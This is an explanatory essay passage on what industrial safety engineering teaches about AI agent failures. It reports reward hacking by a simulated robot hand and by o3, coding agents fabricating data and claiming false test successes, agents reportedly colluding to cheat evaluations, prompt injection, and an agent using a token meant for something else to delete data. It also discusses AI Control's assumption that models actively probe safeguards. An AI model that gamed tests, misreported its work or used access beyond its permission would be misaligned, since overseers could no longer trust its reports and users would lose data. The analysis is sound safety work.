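Manufacturers can also measure a physical sensor's error rate, for example by pointing a scanner at the same target thousands of times and counting its misses. An agent's rate of misreading, however, depends on the task, the wording of the request and everything else in the conversation, and the underlying model may be replaced within months. An agent is therefore unlikely to receive anything like a performance level d rating.

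On the other hand, many software readings have almost no noise. For example, a computer can check within milliseconds whether a folder exists. Gemini CLI and the agent at PocketOS acted on something they could have looked up, or could at least have found out that they couldn't look up, so noisy readings were not the problem. The first lesson is therefore easier to follow in software than on a warehouse floor.

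Unlike an echo or image of a pillar, text can contain instructions. A web page may include a sentence that an agent mistakes for a request from its user, an attack known as prompt injection. The misreading can then change what the agent is trying to do, as well as what it takes to be true.

### Wrong perception and wrong objective

Improving a machine's perception doesn't correct a wrong objective. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by watching short videos and choosing the better attempt. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More accurate sensors on the hand would not have changed this, because the training rewarded whatever looked right to the judges, and they misjudged where the hand was. Adding lines to the picture to make depth easier for the judges to see did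 help.

Later systems have found similar shortcuts that, unlike the one in 2017, did not depend on a camera angle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described one in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but instead it found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. The model needed an accurate picture of the scoring software to exploit it, so better perception made the wrong objective easier to pursue.

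Examples from everyday use are more ambiguous. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had covered up faults with invented data and false test results, and it filled one database with 4,000 fictional people. In *Antigravity bug*, a user said that another coding agent had reported "100% success" in testing a component that had never existed. Each agent may have learned to produce whatever looks like success, or it may have lost track of what it had done. SC Media UK has also carried a report that 1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat on evaluations. If copies of a model can collude, using one to supervise another is riskier than their shared mistakes alone would suggest.

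Giving an agent the true state of the world, as Miao and colleagues did with their simulated car, would help distinguish the two kinds of failure. A developer could repeat Gupta's task and tell the agent that the new folder does not exist. If the agent then creates the folder, the original failure was a perception problem. If it still moves the files and reports success, adding more folder checks will not fix the problem.

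### How far industrial safety carries over

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen without any broken part, because nobody controlled how the parts interact. The PocketOS case closely fits that description. The token was valid, the request was well formed, and Railway's system behaved exactly as documented. Replacing the model with a more careful one would have left the next customer exposed to the same interface. People who draw strong lessons from industry can fairly say that software companies are now rediscovering limited permissions, tested backups and delayed deletion through failures that harm their customers.

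Researchers who doubt that lessons from sensor failures transfer to AI also have a serious reason. An AI model might look for gaps in its safeguards, whereas a sensor fault coincides with a hole in a machine's protective field only by chance. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests safeguards on the assumption that the model is deliberately trying to get past them. If a safeguard fails in one situation out of 10,000, a random fault will rarely occur in that situation, but a model that is looking for it can use it every time. In that case, failure rates from ordinary operation are a poor guide to the risk.

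In the PocketOS case, the agent searched for a way around an obstacle and found a token that its owner had stored for something else. Nothing in the case suggests that it wanted to do harm. An agent can behave this way with only a task and a broad idea of what is allowed, so the doubters' standard is more prudent for agents with access to anything valuable. Some industrial safeguards meet that standard. Unlike a written instruction not to delete anything, which works only as long as the agent follows it, a token without delete permission stops both confused and hostile agents from deleting data with it.
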